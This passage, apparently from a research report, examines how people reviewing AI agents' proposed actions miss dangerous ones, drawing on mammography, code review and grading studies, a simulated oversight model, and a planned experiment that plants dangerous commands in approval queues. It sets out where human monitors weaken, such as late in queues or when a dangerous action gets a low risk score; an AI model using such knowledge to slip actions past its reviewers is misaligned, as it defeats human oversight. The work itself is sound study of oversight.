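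*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) came closer to varying how many actions people review at once. In the study, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person checked some tasks only at the end and others at several points. If something had gone wrong, they looked for the first faulty step, and the agent redid the work from there.

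Zhou and colleagues used a mathematical model to decide when to check an agent's work, based on the time each check takes and the time needed to find and redo mistakes. In one example, they assumed the agent got each step of an image-editing task right 91% of the time. It would then have only a 32% chance of finishing a 12-step task without a mistake, so it makes sense to check sooner. Under the model, a more reliable agent takes more steps between checks.

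Checking the agent's work along the way cut the average time for a task from 265 seconds to 229. Each check also took 38% less time, because people had fewer steps to consider. These checks cut task time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

Smaller groups were evidently quicker to check, but people who had them also checked sooner and more often, so size wasn't the only difference. Zhou and colleagues measured time but don't report what share of mistakes people caught under each schedule. The agent had also carried out each step before anyone checked it. That is fine for a shopping basket, where a mistake wastes a few minutes, but no one can take back an email that has reached the wrong customer.

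## Does changing the order of a queue reduce errors?

Changing the order can reduce errors only if reviewers do better at some positions than at others. Even then, moving one item to a better position pushes another into a worse one, so total errors fall only if the dangerous items tend to get the better positions. Two reviewers can partly avoid this trade-off by working in opposite orders, but this made no measurable difference in a very large breast screening trial.

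### The breast-screening trial

In England, two specialists separately read each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of about 35 women and in the same order. If readers become less vigilant during a batch, both will be least vigilant for the same women. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports the CO-OPS trial, which tested whether it would help if one reader went through the batch in reverse order.

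The researchers expected the benefit to come through disagreements between readers. An alert reader would flag a cancer that a less alert colleague had missed, and a third reader or a group would settle the disagreement and recall the woman for further tests. Opposite orders should therefore produce more disagreements, more recalls and more detected cancers. The trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (2014), treats disagreements as an early sign of the effect, because detecting a change in disagreements would take fewer women than detecting a change in the number of cancers found.

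The trial covered 37,688 batches from 1,194,147 women, read by 360 specialists at 46 centres. Software randomly assigned each batch to one of four arrangements: both readers forwards, both backwards, only the first backwards, or only the second backwards. Because both readers sometimes went backwards, neither could tell from their own order whether the other was using the same one.

| Outcome, as a share of women screened | Opposite orders | Same order | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
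|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found | 0.88% | 0.87% | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Recalled for tests | 4.14% | 4.17% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

The trial was large enough for this result to be informative. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had hoped for one extra cancer detected per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points, which is just outside the interval. They also found no effect among the first and last five women in each batch, where any difference in vigilance should have been largest, or at the 16 centres where the second reader couldn't see the first reader's decision.

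Of the women assigned to opposite orders, 13% didn't have their mammograms read as planned, which would dilute any benefit. In the protocol, the researchers expected readers to depart from the set order in about one case in 500, but in the opposite-order group it happened in about one in 12. A company that reorders an approval queue should probably check whether its reviewers follow the new order.

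### Why a benefit was unlikely

Readers were about as likely to find a cancer in the 40th woman of a batch as in the first, so the opposite order had no decline in vigilance to offset. Simple arithmetic shows that even a moderate decline would have made hardly any difference.

Suppose each reader misses a share m₁ of cancers in the first half of a batch and m₂ in the second. Suppose also that the two readers' misses are independent, and that a cancer is found if either reader flags it. If they work in the same order, both miss an average of (m₁² + m₂²)/2 of the cancers. If they work in opposite orders, both miss m₁m₂. Subtracting one from the other gives:

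gain in the share of cancers found = (m₂ − m₁)² / 2

If each reader's catch rate falls from 90% to 70%, reading in opposite orders raises the pair's catch rate from 95% to 97%. But the gain is proportional to the square of the fall, so a fall of 3 points, about what the Norwegian radiologists showed over a long run of cases, raises the pair's rate by less than 0.05 points. That is about one more cancer caught for every 2,200 that women have.

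The trial was designed to detect a gain of one extra cancer found per 2,000 women screened. If about 11 women in every 1,000 had a cancer that readers could find, each reader's detection rate would have had to fall by about 30 percentage points between the first and second halves of a batch for reordering to produce that gain. This assumes that all cancers are equally hard to spot. If tired readers missed mainly the subtle ones, a smaller average fall would be enough, but some fall would still be necessary.

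The first reader's recall rate fell from 6.4% of women at the start of a batch to 4.6% at the 40th position, yet opposite orders didn't produce more disagreements than the same order. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers differ in what they find suspicious. Two readers who both start at the top of the list may each recall a few extra women, but different ones. Reversing one reader's order would then change which women get needless tests without changing how many do.

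### Bugs in the last file

Code review is a more promising place to change the order, because reviewers seem to find fewer bugs in later files. GitHub and similar tools list changed files alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short files. The first and last files each contained a bug, which the researchers didn't mention. To test whether position matters, they swapped these two files for about half of the participants by renaming them.

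One bug was a missed case, so customers at membership level 2 didn't get the discount specified in the documentation. The other was a missing `break` statement, which made the program overcharge for shipping to the UK.

| Bug | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Missed case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

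Only the difference for the missed case is statistically significant by itself. But every participant had one bug in the first file and one in the last, so we can also compare each person's results in the two positions. Of those who found exactly one bug, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 found the one in the last. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 1.5% of the time. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. More than 70% of participants thought the position of the bugs had made no difference.

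The experiment doesn't show that either order was better overall. Participants found 58 of a possible 112 bugs when the file with the missed case came first, and 44 of a possible 100 when it came last. That difference could easily be chance. If the missed case were much more harmful than the missing `break`, it would make sense to put its file first, but someone would have to know that before the review.

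Fregnan and colleagues also found that later files received fewer comments in real projects, even after accounting for the size of each change. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for missed bugs in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change it included a bug fix for that file. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a missed bug, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth position.

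This is weak evidence that position causes missed bugs, as Rahman and colleagues acknowledge. The correlation with position was only about 0.02, and only pull requests with at least 30 files have a thirtieth file, so the comparison mixes position with size. The measure is also very broad. It labels more than half of all files as faulty, and it can count a bug as missed in review even if someone introduced it elsewhere or no reviewer could have seen it.

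Researchers have proposed alternatives to alphabetical order. Some group related files or use similarity to highlight files that need attention. Another puts the largest changes first, which, according to Rahman and colleagues, brings error-prone files forward. In the group's earlier survey of 1,355 developers, only 10.2% considered alphabetical order the best. This suggests that developers want a different order, but it doesn't show that they would find more bugs with one.

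### Surnames at the end of the alphabet

Canvas, a system that universities use to collect and grade coursework, sorts submissions by surname unless the setting is changed. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, examined eight years of grades at a large American university. Work that a grader marked 50th to 60th scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten pieces, after controls for students' past grades and backgrounds. Later work also scored lower when the grading order was unrelated to surname.

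Some of this fall may come from how the researchers measured order. They used the last time a grader changed a mark, so work whose mark a grader went back and changed would count as graded late. Work submitted late could also be weaker, although the result was similar without the last 10% of submissions to arrive.

The evidence about surnames is stronger. *Keeping up with the Joneses?* (2024), a news article from the University of Michigan School of Information, reports that students with surnames from A to E scored 0.3 points out of 100 higher when graded alphabetically than when graded in random order, while students with surnames late in the alphabet scored 0.3 points lower. The advantage reversed among the roughly 5% of graders who worked from Z to A. Differences between the students can't easily explain that reversal.

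Pei and colleagues recommend grading in random order. This would spread the errors more fairly, because the same students wouldn't come last every time. It wouldn't make graders more consistent or reduce the number of errors, because some student would still be graded fiftieth.

The grades also fell over time, while Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse. If reviewers of agents' actions became stricter over time, as the graders did, they would wrongly reject more of the later actions, and moving dangerous actions to the front could lower the catch rate. A company would need to know whether its reviewers become stricter or more lenient before choosing an order.

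### Radiologists who choose their own order

Reviewers could also choose the order themselves, since they may know which cases need a fresh mind. *Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez and colleagues, 2018) tested how this affects speed, using 2.4 million radiological diagnoses. Doctors tended to depart from their assigned queue by grouping similar cases and taking the quickest first, and they did so more as they gained experience.

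Cases were assigned to doctors' queues at random, so the researchers could estimate the effect of departing from the queue order rather than just compare doctors who rearranged their work with those who didn't. On average, departures slowed doctors down, especially when they took the quickest cases first. Doctors worked faster when similar cases happened to arrive together but more slowly when they grouped the cases themselves, evidently because arranging the repetition took more time than it saved.

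The study measured speed, not missed diagnoses, so a slower order might still have been more accurate. For approvals, it suggests letting software do any grouping. It is also a reason to be wary of clearing the easy prompts first. Choosing them takes time, and the difficult ones are left until the reviewer has already made many decisions.

### Which order might suit an agent's actions?

Software can only reorder requests that are waiting at the same time. A coding agent usually waits for the developer to answer each request before making the next one. Reordering is more useful when many agents share one reviewer, or when a person reviews a list of proposed actions or changed files.

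| Order | How it could help | Most relevant evidence | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Keeps each agent's steps in sequence | No test showing fewer errors | Actions that agents take last, such as publishing, always come late |
| Random | No kind of action always comes last | The surname gap, which depended on grading order | Separates steps that explain one another |
| Riskiest first | Gives dangerous actions the best attention | Reviewers found more bugs in the first file | A dangerous action with a low risk score comes last |
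| Similar items together | Lets the reviewer reuse the same rule and facts | Faster radiology when similar cases arrived together | Habituation, and more influence from the previous verdict |
| Opposite orders for two reviewers | Every action comes early for someone | No benefit in CO-OPS | A second reviewer's time, and reading some steps backwards |

Riskiest first is the only one of these orders meant to put the more dangerous actions where reviewers catch the most errors, so it could help the most when there is just one reviewer. How much it helps depends on how accurate the risk score is. Suppose a reviewer handles 100 actions, ten of them dangerous, and catches 60% of the dangerous ones in the first half and 40% in the second. In random order, the reviewer catches five on average. If a risk score puts eight of the ten in the first half, the reviewer catches 5.6 on average. If the score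 is misleading and puts only three there, the average falls to 4.6.

Reviewers may also notice that the end of the queue is nearly always safe and stop reading it carefully. If this lowered the catch rate in the second half to 10%, the good risk score would give no benefit, because the reviewer would again catch five. Hiding the scores might help a little, but reviewers would probably still notice the pattern. Radiology departments already use AI to put urgent scans first, but according to Liew, there is limited real-world evidence on how this affects their work.

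Grouping similar actions is different from grouping related ones. Ten deletions requested by ten agents are similar, and a reviewer can check each against the same rule. Copying customer records into a folder and then publishing that folder are related actions, although they look nothing alike. A queue sorted by type of action would separate them and hide the leak. It would also create long runs of nearly identical prompts, where habituation should be strongest. Among asylum judges and the Old Bailey juries, the previous decision also had more influence when successive cases were alike.

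Random order has a similar problem if it shuffles single steps. A reviewer who sees an agent publish a folder before seeing what it put there lacks the most useful evidence. The software could instead shuffle whole tasks and keep each task's steps in order. That would stop one team's agents from always coming last, but each task's final steps would still come after its earlier ones.

Having two reviewers work through a queue in opposite orders would help more with approvals than with mammograms if reviewers really get worse as steeply as Anthropic's testers seemed to. Suppose two reviewers each refuse 17% of dangerous commands in the first half of a queue and 5% in the second, and a refusal by either one stops the command. One reviewer alone stops 11% of the dangerous commands. Two stop just over 20% if they work in the same order and just over 21% if they work in opposite orders, so nearly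 all of the improvement comes from adding the second reviewer.

Even this assumes that the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. If both tend to miss the same obscure commands, the second will catch fewer additional errors. Two reviewers who can each block an action will also refuse more safe actions than one would. Some CO-OPS readers found working backwards harder because they also had to reverse the paperwork. A reviewer reading an agent's task from the last step to the first would have a worse problem, because the early steps often explain the later ones.

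### Can asking a person less often be safer?

Which actions a person reviews may matter more than their order. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates an agent with a guard, a program that scores each action's risk from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a human reviewer. Lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more actions, but this seems to improve safety only until the reviewer tires.

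The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity, and then gets steadily worse:

chance of catching a dangerous action = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity)

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards. Dangerous actions can get through either because the guard never sends them to the reviewer or because a tired reviewer approves them.

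Suppose a reviewer has the capacity to review 25 of 100 actions, and ten of the 100 are dangerous. The ten actions with the highest risk scores include five of the dangerous ones, the next 30 include four, and the last 60 include one. The table shows the average number of dangerous actions that get through if the dangerous actions are spread evenly within each group.

| Actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions sent | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions that get through |
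|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 riskiest | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| The 40 riskiest | 9 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| All 100, in mixed order | 10 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| All 100, with the 40 riskiest first | 10 | 8.8 | 1.2 |

Sending a reviewer all 100 actions in mixed order lets through almost three times as many dangerous ones as sending only 40. The extra 60 include only one dangerous action, and checking them tires the reviewer before some of the other dangerous actions arrive.

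The last row shows that this depends on the order. If the 40 riskiest actions come first, the reviewer handles them before the other 60 can cause fatigue, and still has some chance of catching the tenth. In this model, extra reviews do harm only when they come before a dangerous action. Putting the riskiest actions first avoids that harm, but only if all the actions are waiting at once. When they arrive one by one over a day, the software can't sort actions that haven't arrived, so it can protect the reviewer's attention only by requesting fewer reviews. The model also leaves out the time that 60 more reviews would take and any safe actions the reviewer would wrongly refuse.

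Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions, deliberately weighted towards difficult ones, of which 83 needed a person's approval or should not have run at all. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% for sending everything. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72% and let through 22%, compared with 39% for sending everything. These failure rates are high partly because the guard was poor at telling the difficult actions apart.

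The study had no human reviewers, and Turan chose the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data. The result follows directly from assuming that reviewers tire this way, as Turan acknowledges. Turan was also the only person who labelled the actions. Three AI personas standing in for human reviewers agreed only moderately when they labelled the same actions, so what counts as a dangerous action is uncertain.

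The assumed curve doesn't match the evidence from real reviewers well. After 200 cases, English screening readers had lost little or none of their ability to find cancers, whereas the simulated reviewer with a capacity of 25 would be catching one in five dangerous actions. Anthropic's testers refused 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions, which is worse than the simulated reviewer ever gets. Asking them less often might have prevented some of the later decline, but a guard that let the remaining actions run would have to miss very few dangerous ones for there to be an overall benefit.

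Yan's experiment came close to testing this policy on people. Participants who answered 10 prompts caught no more of the overreaching actions than those who answered 18, but even 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

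## How can the order of an approval queue be tested by experiment?

A team can hide a few dangerous actions in a queue of harmless ones, choose at random whether each reviewer sees them early or late, and compare the share that reviewers refuse in each case. With about 160 reviewers, each answering 500 prompts over five sessions, the team could detect a fall in that share from 17% to 12%. It can also use the same sessions to compare two queue orders and two batch sizes.

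Each reviewer sees ten dangerous commands, some early in the queue and some late, so the team can compare the same person's decisions at both points. Anthropic's testers each saw only one dangerous command, which doesn't allow that comparison.

### What each reviewer does

Suppose a company has many agents whose requests all go to one team of reviewers, and the experimenters copy that queue in a test environment. A session has 20 tasks from 20 agents, with five approval prompts per task, or 100 prompts. At 16 seconds a prompt, the median for short descriptions in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, a session takes about 27 minutes.

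Sixteen of the tasks in each session are ordinary. The other four each contain a planted test item with a known right answer. Two of these items are dangerous, and two are safe but look similar. For example, the dangerous version of a clean-up task deletes old branches from the server that a whole team shares, while the safe version deletes them from a copy that only the agent uses. The experimenters write 20 such tasks, each in both versions. Over the five sessions, each reviewer sees each of these tasks once, ten in the dangerous version and ten in the safe one. The software randomly chooses which ten are dangerous.

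The safe versions measure false rejections. Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that, without that measure, a reviewer who rejects everything would seem to detect errors perfectly. Ordinary test runs wouldn't be enough, because a reviewer could separate them from the dangerous items just by refusing any command that deletes something.

| What varies | Settings | How the software assigns it |
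|---|---|---|
| Position of the planted items | All four in the first 25 prompts, or all four in the last 25 | At random for each session |
| Queue order | Arrival order, with different agents' steps mixed together, or one whole task at a time | By session, in a balanced sequence |
| Batch size | One prompt awaiting an answer, or five, each with its own answer | By session, in a balanced sequence |
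| Prevalence | 2 dangerous actions per 100 prompts, or 10 | By reviewer |

The four planted items stay in the same part of the session because seeing a dangerous action may put the reviewer on guard. If every session had one dangerous action early and another late, only the late one would follow another dangerous action. Each reviewer completes five sessions, with the planted items early in three and late in two, or the reverse.

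Reviewers should see the same information at both batch sizes, so a screen that asks about one prompt should still list the other four. To test a single verdict on a whole group, the experimenters could replace the five pairs of buttons with one pair. Each refusal would then count as rejecting all five actions, including the safe ones.

The software moves whole tasks and keeps each task's steps in order, so the same steps come before the dangerous one wherever the task appears. This also keeps late prompts from differing in kind from early ones, as they often do in ordinary logs. When prompts are shown in arrival order, the software mixes the steps of five tasks at a time but keeps each agent's own steps in sequence.

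An order that puts the riskiest tasks first needs a separate comparison, because the risk score then determines where each dangerous task appears. Experimenters would give reviewers the same tasks in arrival order and in risk order, then compare the overall catch rates. The planted tasks should include dangerous ones with low scores, in the proportion that the real scoring software produces. Otherwise the experiment would miss the main danger of risk order, that reviewers stop reading near the end.

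### Writing actions with a known right answer

The right answer to an approval request can depend on context the reviewer lacks. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes an online approval game with 40,000 plays, in which several prompts were controversial for this reason. One involved letting an agent see a file of personal settings for the command line, which discloses passwords for online services if the user keeps them there but is less risky otherwise. A reviewer who allows such a request may be right about their own computer and still be counted as having missed a threat.

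Each reviewer therefore needs a short description of the project, with the facts that make an action safe or dangerous. Several experienced people should judge every planted item independently, with no time limit, and the experimenters should drop any item on which those judges disagree.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests something similar for cases taken from past activity. It recommends putting invented failures, known bad outputs and replays of near misses into the approval stream. The right answer to an invented case is known from the start. To establish the right answer for a past case, the report suggests having people evaluate it with enough time and resources, then comparing their evaluation with what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

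Planted items show only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error the experimenters thought to plant, as Gan and Gan note. A team that plants only deletions learns little about whether its reviewers would notice a payment to the wrong supplier.

### Showing a dangerous command without running it

Experimenters can keep a dangerous command from running by changing only the text of a prompt, as Anthropic did. Replacing the live agent with recordings is even safer. The experimenters record agents doing the 20 tasks, edit the recordings and play them back. The "allow" and "refuse" buttons only log the answer and the time.

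The recording has to continue plausibly whether the reviewer allows or refuses an action. After a request to delete something, for example, the next screen shows either that the deletion succeeded or that the agent skipped that step. The prompts that follow are the same in both cases, so every reviewer sees the same queue, regardless of how a live agent might have responded to a refusal.

The test environment should contain no real passwords or customer records and have no connection to the company's systems. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how agents deal with manipulative websites, and gave the agents fictional personal information for tasks such as online checkout. Fictional customer records would work here too, as long as they look real enough for reviewers to care about them.

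### Balanced sequences and carry-over

Every reviewer works with all four combinations of queue order and batch size. If everyone followed the same sequence, they would be more practiced but also more bored by the last combination. One session can also affect the next (carry-over). For example, a reviewer who has learned to skim batches of five may skim single prompts the next day.

A Latin square deals with the first problem by putting each condition in each session equally often. A balanced Latin square also makes each condition follow every other condition equally often, so that no condition always benefits or suffers from the same predecessor. The conditions are A (arrival order, single prompts), B (arrival order, batches), C (task by task, single prompts) and D (task by task, batches). The software randomly assigns 40 reviewers to each row.

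| Reviewers | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 40 | A | B | D | C | C |
| Second 40 | B | C | A | D | D |
| Third 40 | C | D | B | A | A |
| Fourth 40 | D | A | C | B | B |

The first four sessions form the balanced square. In the fifth, everyone repeats their fourth condition, so each condition also follows itself once. This makes it easier to separate the effect of the current condition from the lingering effect of the previous one. Holding sessions on different days should also help, although in the studies of security warnings people recovered only partly overnight.

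This design works if carry-over is modest and fades within a session or so. It doesn't suit tests of prevalence, because someone who has learned that one action in ten is dangerous won't forget it by the next day. The experimenters should therefore assign each reviewer to one prevalence for the whole experiment, and do the same for training or feedback. If colleagues talk about what they are seeing, the experimenters may need to assign whole teams to the same condition.

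Sometimes the batch is the natural unit to randomize. In the English breast-screening trial, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had software choose the reading order just before a reader opened each batch, so nobody could look at the cases and then move them to a different condition. Software for an approval queue could do the same at the start of each session. It should also log the order in which reviewers actually answered, since some will skip ahead.

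### What to measure

The experimenters should choose one main comparison before collecting data, or they may be tempted to report whichever of a dozen differences looks largest. In this experiment, the main comparison is between the catch rate for planted items in the first 25 prompts and the rate in the last 25.

Researchers also need to calculate the false rejection rate, once from the safe versions of the planted tasks and once from ordinary prompts. They can then use it with the catch rate to calculate reviewers' sensitivity (d′) and decision threshold.

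Time per prompt measures how long reviewers spend under each arrangement, but not how well they review, because someone who answers quickly may have recognised a routine command or may have stopped reading.

The experiment should measure reviewers' decisions rather than their opinions of the actions. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts said they disagreed with 44% of the erroneous assessments and 10% of the correct ones. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, barely more than the 17% they revised where it was right. A reviewer might similarly doubt a command and still allow it.

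### Separating habituation, the gambler's fallacy and contrast

A mixed-effects logistic regression can estimate several influences on each decision at once. "Logistic" means that it predicts the log-odds of a refusal, and "mixed-effects" means that it allows for some reviewers being stricter than others and some items being easier to recognise. The model is:

log-odds of refusing = b₀ + b₁ × dangerous + b₂ × position + b₃ × dangerous × position + b₄ × previous refusal + b₅ × neighbour's risk + condition + reviewer + item

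"Dangerous" is 1 for a dangerous action and 0 for a safe one. "Position" is the number of prompts the reviewer has already answered in the session, and "previous refusal" is 1 if they refused the last one. "Neighbour's risk" is how risky the preceding action looks to people who rate it beforehand without seeing the other actions. The condition terms cover queue order, batch size, the session number and the previous session's condition. The reviewer term should also let the effect of position differ between people, because some may get much worse during a session and others not at all.

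| Explanation | Position (b₂) | Previous refusal (b₄) | Neighbour's risk (b₅) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation or decision fatigue | Negative | About zero | About zero |
| Gambler's fallacy | About zero | Negative | About zero |
| Contrast | About zero | About zero | Negative |
| Assimilation | About zero | Zero or positive | Positive |

Varying a request's position in the queue can't by itself separate habituation from fatigue. To separate them, the experimenters could also change the look of the prompts for half of the reviewers, which should reduce habituation but wouldn't reduce fatigue.

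Varying the risk of the preceding prompt is a fair test of contrast only if that prompt carries no information about the next action. In arrival order, the preceding prompt usually comes from an unrelated agent, so the software can choose it at random. It can be either a test run or something that looks riskier but is clearly acceptable, such as an agent deleting its own temporary folder. Nearly everyone should approve both, so the previous verdict stays the same while the risk varies. In task order, the preceding step belongs to the same task and may rightly affect the decision, so this comparison must exclude those sessions. That leaves about 400 dangerous items after each kind of prompt, enough to detect a difference of about 7 percentage points.

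The coefficient for the previous refusal is less trustworthy, because refusals are not randomly assigned. Estimating each reviewer's strictness from the same decisions also biases the coefficient, so the analyst should use the reviewer's refusal rate in other sessions and check the result by shuffling. The sample should at least be large enough. If reviewers refuse 3% of prompts, 160 reviewers will produce about 2,400 refusals, enough to measure the refusal rate on the next prompt to within 0.7 percentage points.

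The coefficient b₃ measures whether reviewers get worse at telling dangerous actions from safe ones (their sensitivity) as the session goes on, but the logistic model's estimate can be misleading. If the catch rate fell from 17% to 5% and the false rejection rate from 3% to 0.5%, sensitivity would be unchanged, but a logistic model would give a b₃ of about +0.5 between the early and late prompts, as if reviewers had improved. A probit model, which replaces log-odds with the z-scores used to calculate d′, would give zero. The analyst should therefore fit both models and base any conclusion about sensitivity on the probit one.

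Mixed models sometimes fail when there are few decisions per person. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) had this problem with tests of airport baggage screeners in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They instead used generalised estimating equations, which estimate the average effect across people and allow for similarity among each person's answers. Both methods gave very similar results.

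### How many reviewers?

If every decision were independent, the number of planted dangerous items needed in each arm of the comparison would be:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a drop from 17% to 5%, as Anthropic reported, takes 103 decisions per arm, while detecting a drop from 17% to 12% takes 774.

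But ten decisions by one person aren't independent, since a careful reviewer will probably catch several dangerous items and a careless one none. If each arm has different reviewers, the team must multiply the sample by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of planted dangerous items per reviewer, and ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same reviewer. With ten items and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9.

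The correlation helps when each reviewer contributes to both arms, because a careful reviewer then raises the early and late rates together. If each reviewer's items are split evenly between the arms, the multiplier is 1 − ρ, or 0.9. *Design effect in multicenter studies* (Vierron and Giraudeau, 2009) shows that clustering can reduce or increase a study's power, depending on how the two groups are spread across the clusters.

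| Catch rates to tell apart | Decisions per arm if independent | Reviewers needed, each seeing early and late items | Reviewers needed, each in only one arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% and 5% | 103 | 19 | 40 |
| 17% and 12% | 774 | 140 | 296 |

A study with 19 reviewers would be too unreliable, because it would yield only about five catches among the late items on average, and the formula assumes that every reviewer declines by the same amount. The target of 160 allows for some dropouts and for the uneven split of five sessions. Testing prevalence requires a second group of about the same size, because each reviewer sees only one prevalence.

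With 160 reviewers, the experiment could detect a difference between the declines in the two queue orders only if it were about 10 points or more. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about four times as many reviewers as detecting a 5-point decline.

The breast-screening trial had a much smaller design effect. For batches of 40 women, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.002 and reported a design effect of 1.09, although the formula gives 1.08. This raised the required sample from 501,361 to 546,890 women in each arm. The correlation was small because cancer is rare and knowing that one woman in a batch has it barely helps predict whether the next one does. An approval experiment measures the same person's habits ten times, so its correlation should be higher.

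The trial's final results list correlations of 16% to 21% within batches. These come from a logistic model and describe an underlying scale rather than the yes-or-no outcomes, so they don't contradict the 0.002. If the team put 0.21 into the formula, the design effect would be about 9 and they would recruit far too many people.

The correlation in baggage screening appears to be about 0.02, judging by how many planted images Buser and colleagues needed to rank screeners reliably. Certified screeners are probably more alike than people who approve agents' actions, only some of whom read the prompts. We therefore use 0.1 as a cautious guess, which a pilot study could improve.

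### What airports learned from planting threats

Airports have tested screeners this way for years. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Buser and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The target was to show a false threat in 2.9% of bags.

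Screeners who did well on the planted images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener one standard deviation above average on the planted images had about 46% higher odds of passing a covert test. This is good evidence that planted items can measure how well screeners detect real ones. But screeners found 79% of the real items and a higher share of the planted images, so the planted catch rate probably overstates how many real threats they would stop.

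Planted threats may be easier to spot than real ones because some look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images containing planted threats. The screeners judged that 24% had visual faults, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, and 26% showed an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. At least one of these problems affected 34% of all the images, 65% of those with the threat among loose items in a tray, and 8% of those with the threat inside a bag.

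Reviewers might recognize a planted command as a test because it has nothing to do with the agent's task or because its description doesn't sound like the agent. The best way to avoid this is probably to start from a real request and change one detail. After the last session, the experimenters can ask reviewers which prompts they thought were tests, and check whether the results change when those prompts are excluded.

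Planted items may also become easier to recognise when they are repeated. At the airport, the average detection rate rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they had seen the same images before. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. In an approval experiment, no reviewer should see the same planted item twice.

Planting threats also makes them more common, which can change how people search. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that people in an artificial screening task missed four times as many threats when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. If one real action in 1,000 is dangerous, an experiment in which 2 in 100 are dangerous has about 20 times the real prevalence, and reviewers will probably catch more than they would at work. Comparing the groups with 2% and 10% would at least show how strongly prevalence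 affects reviewers.

Airports insert test cases partly to raise prevalence, which they hope will keep screeners alert. The evidence that this works is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people check each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly, but this also increased false alarms. Immediate feedback could therefore be useful in training, but an experiment on queue order should give feedback only at the end.

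People may miss rare targets because they demand more evidence before reporting one, or because they stop paying attention. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* argues for the second explanation. If reviewers' minds wander, their sensitivity should fall, and a different queue order or a break might help. If they only demand more evidence, reminding them how much harm a missed danger can do might be enough.

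### Testing people on their own projects

Developers working on their own projects have more at stake than paid testers, and they know which files matter. An experiment could pay testers a bonus that shrinks each time they allow a dangerous action or refuse a safe one, but money is an imperfect substitute for having your own work at risk.

A team could therefore run the main experiment in the test environment and then check the result with a few planted prompts in real work. If a developer answers 50 prompts a day and one in 200 is planted, it takes 40 working days to collect ten decisions on planted prompts. If only one real action in 1,000 is dangerous, even this rate would make dangerous prompts six times as common as they normally are.

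Live tests need stricter safeguards than tests on a recording. When an airport screener reports a planted threat, the system removes it from the image and the screener must judge the real bag again. An approval system should likewise follow every planted prompt with the real command and ask for a new decision, so that an answer to the false command never authorises the real one. A second safeguard, such as an automated check that can block dangerous actions, should cover the real queue throughout the test, because one of the orders being tested may be worse than the usual one. Someone on duty also needs to know which prompts are planted, in case a reviewer reports one as an emergency.

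In the breast-screening trial, the director of each centre gave consent rather than the individual readers, because changing the reading order left the rest of the readers' work the same. Showing employees fake dangerous commands is more intrusive, so each employee should be able to agree or decline. Before they decide, the team should tell them that some prompts over the coming months will be tests, but not which ones or what it is comparing.

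Mitchell and colleagues suggest that when a reviewer misses a planted error, the employer could offer them a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers might use the data to evaluate performance. Reviewers may then learn to pass the tests instead of reviewing well, for example by refusing anything that looks unusual.

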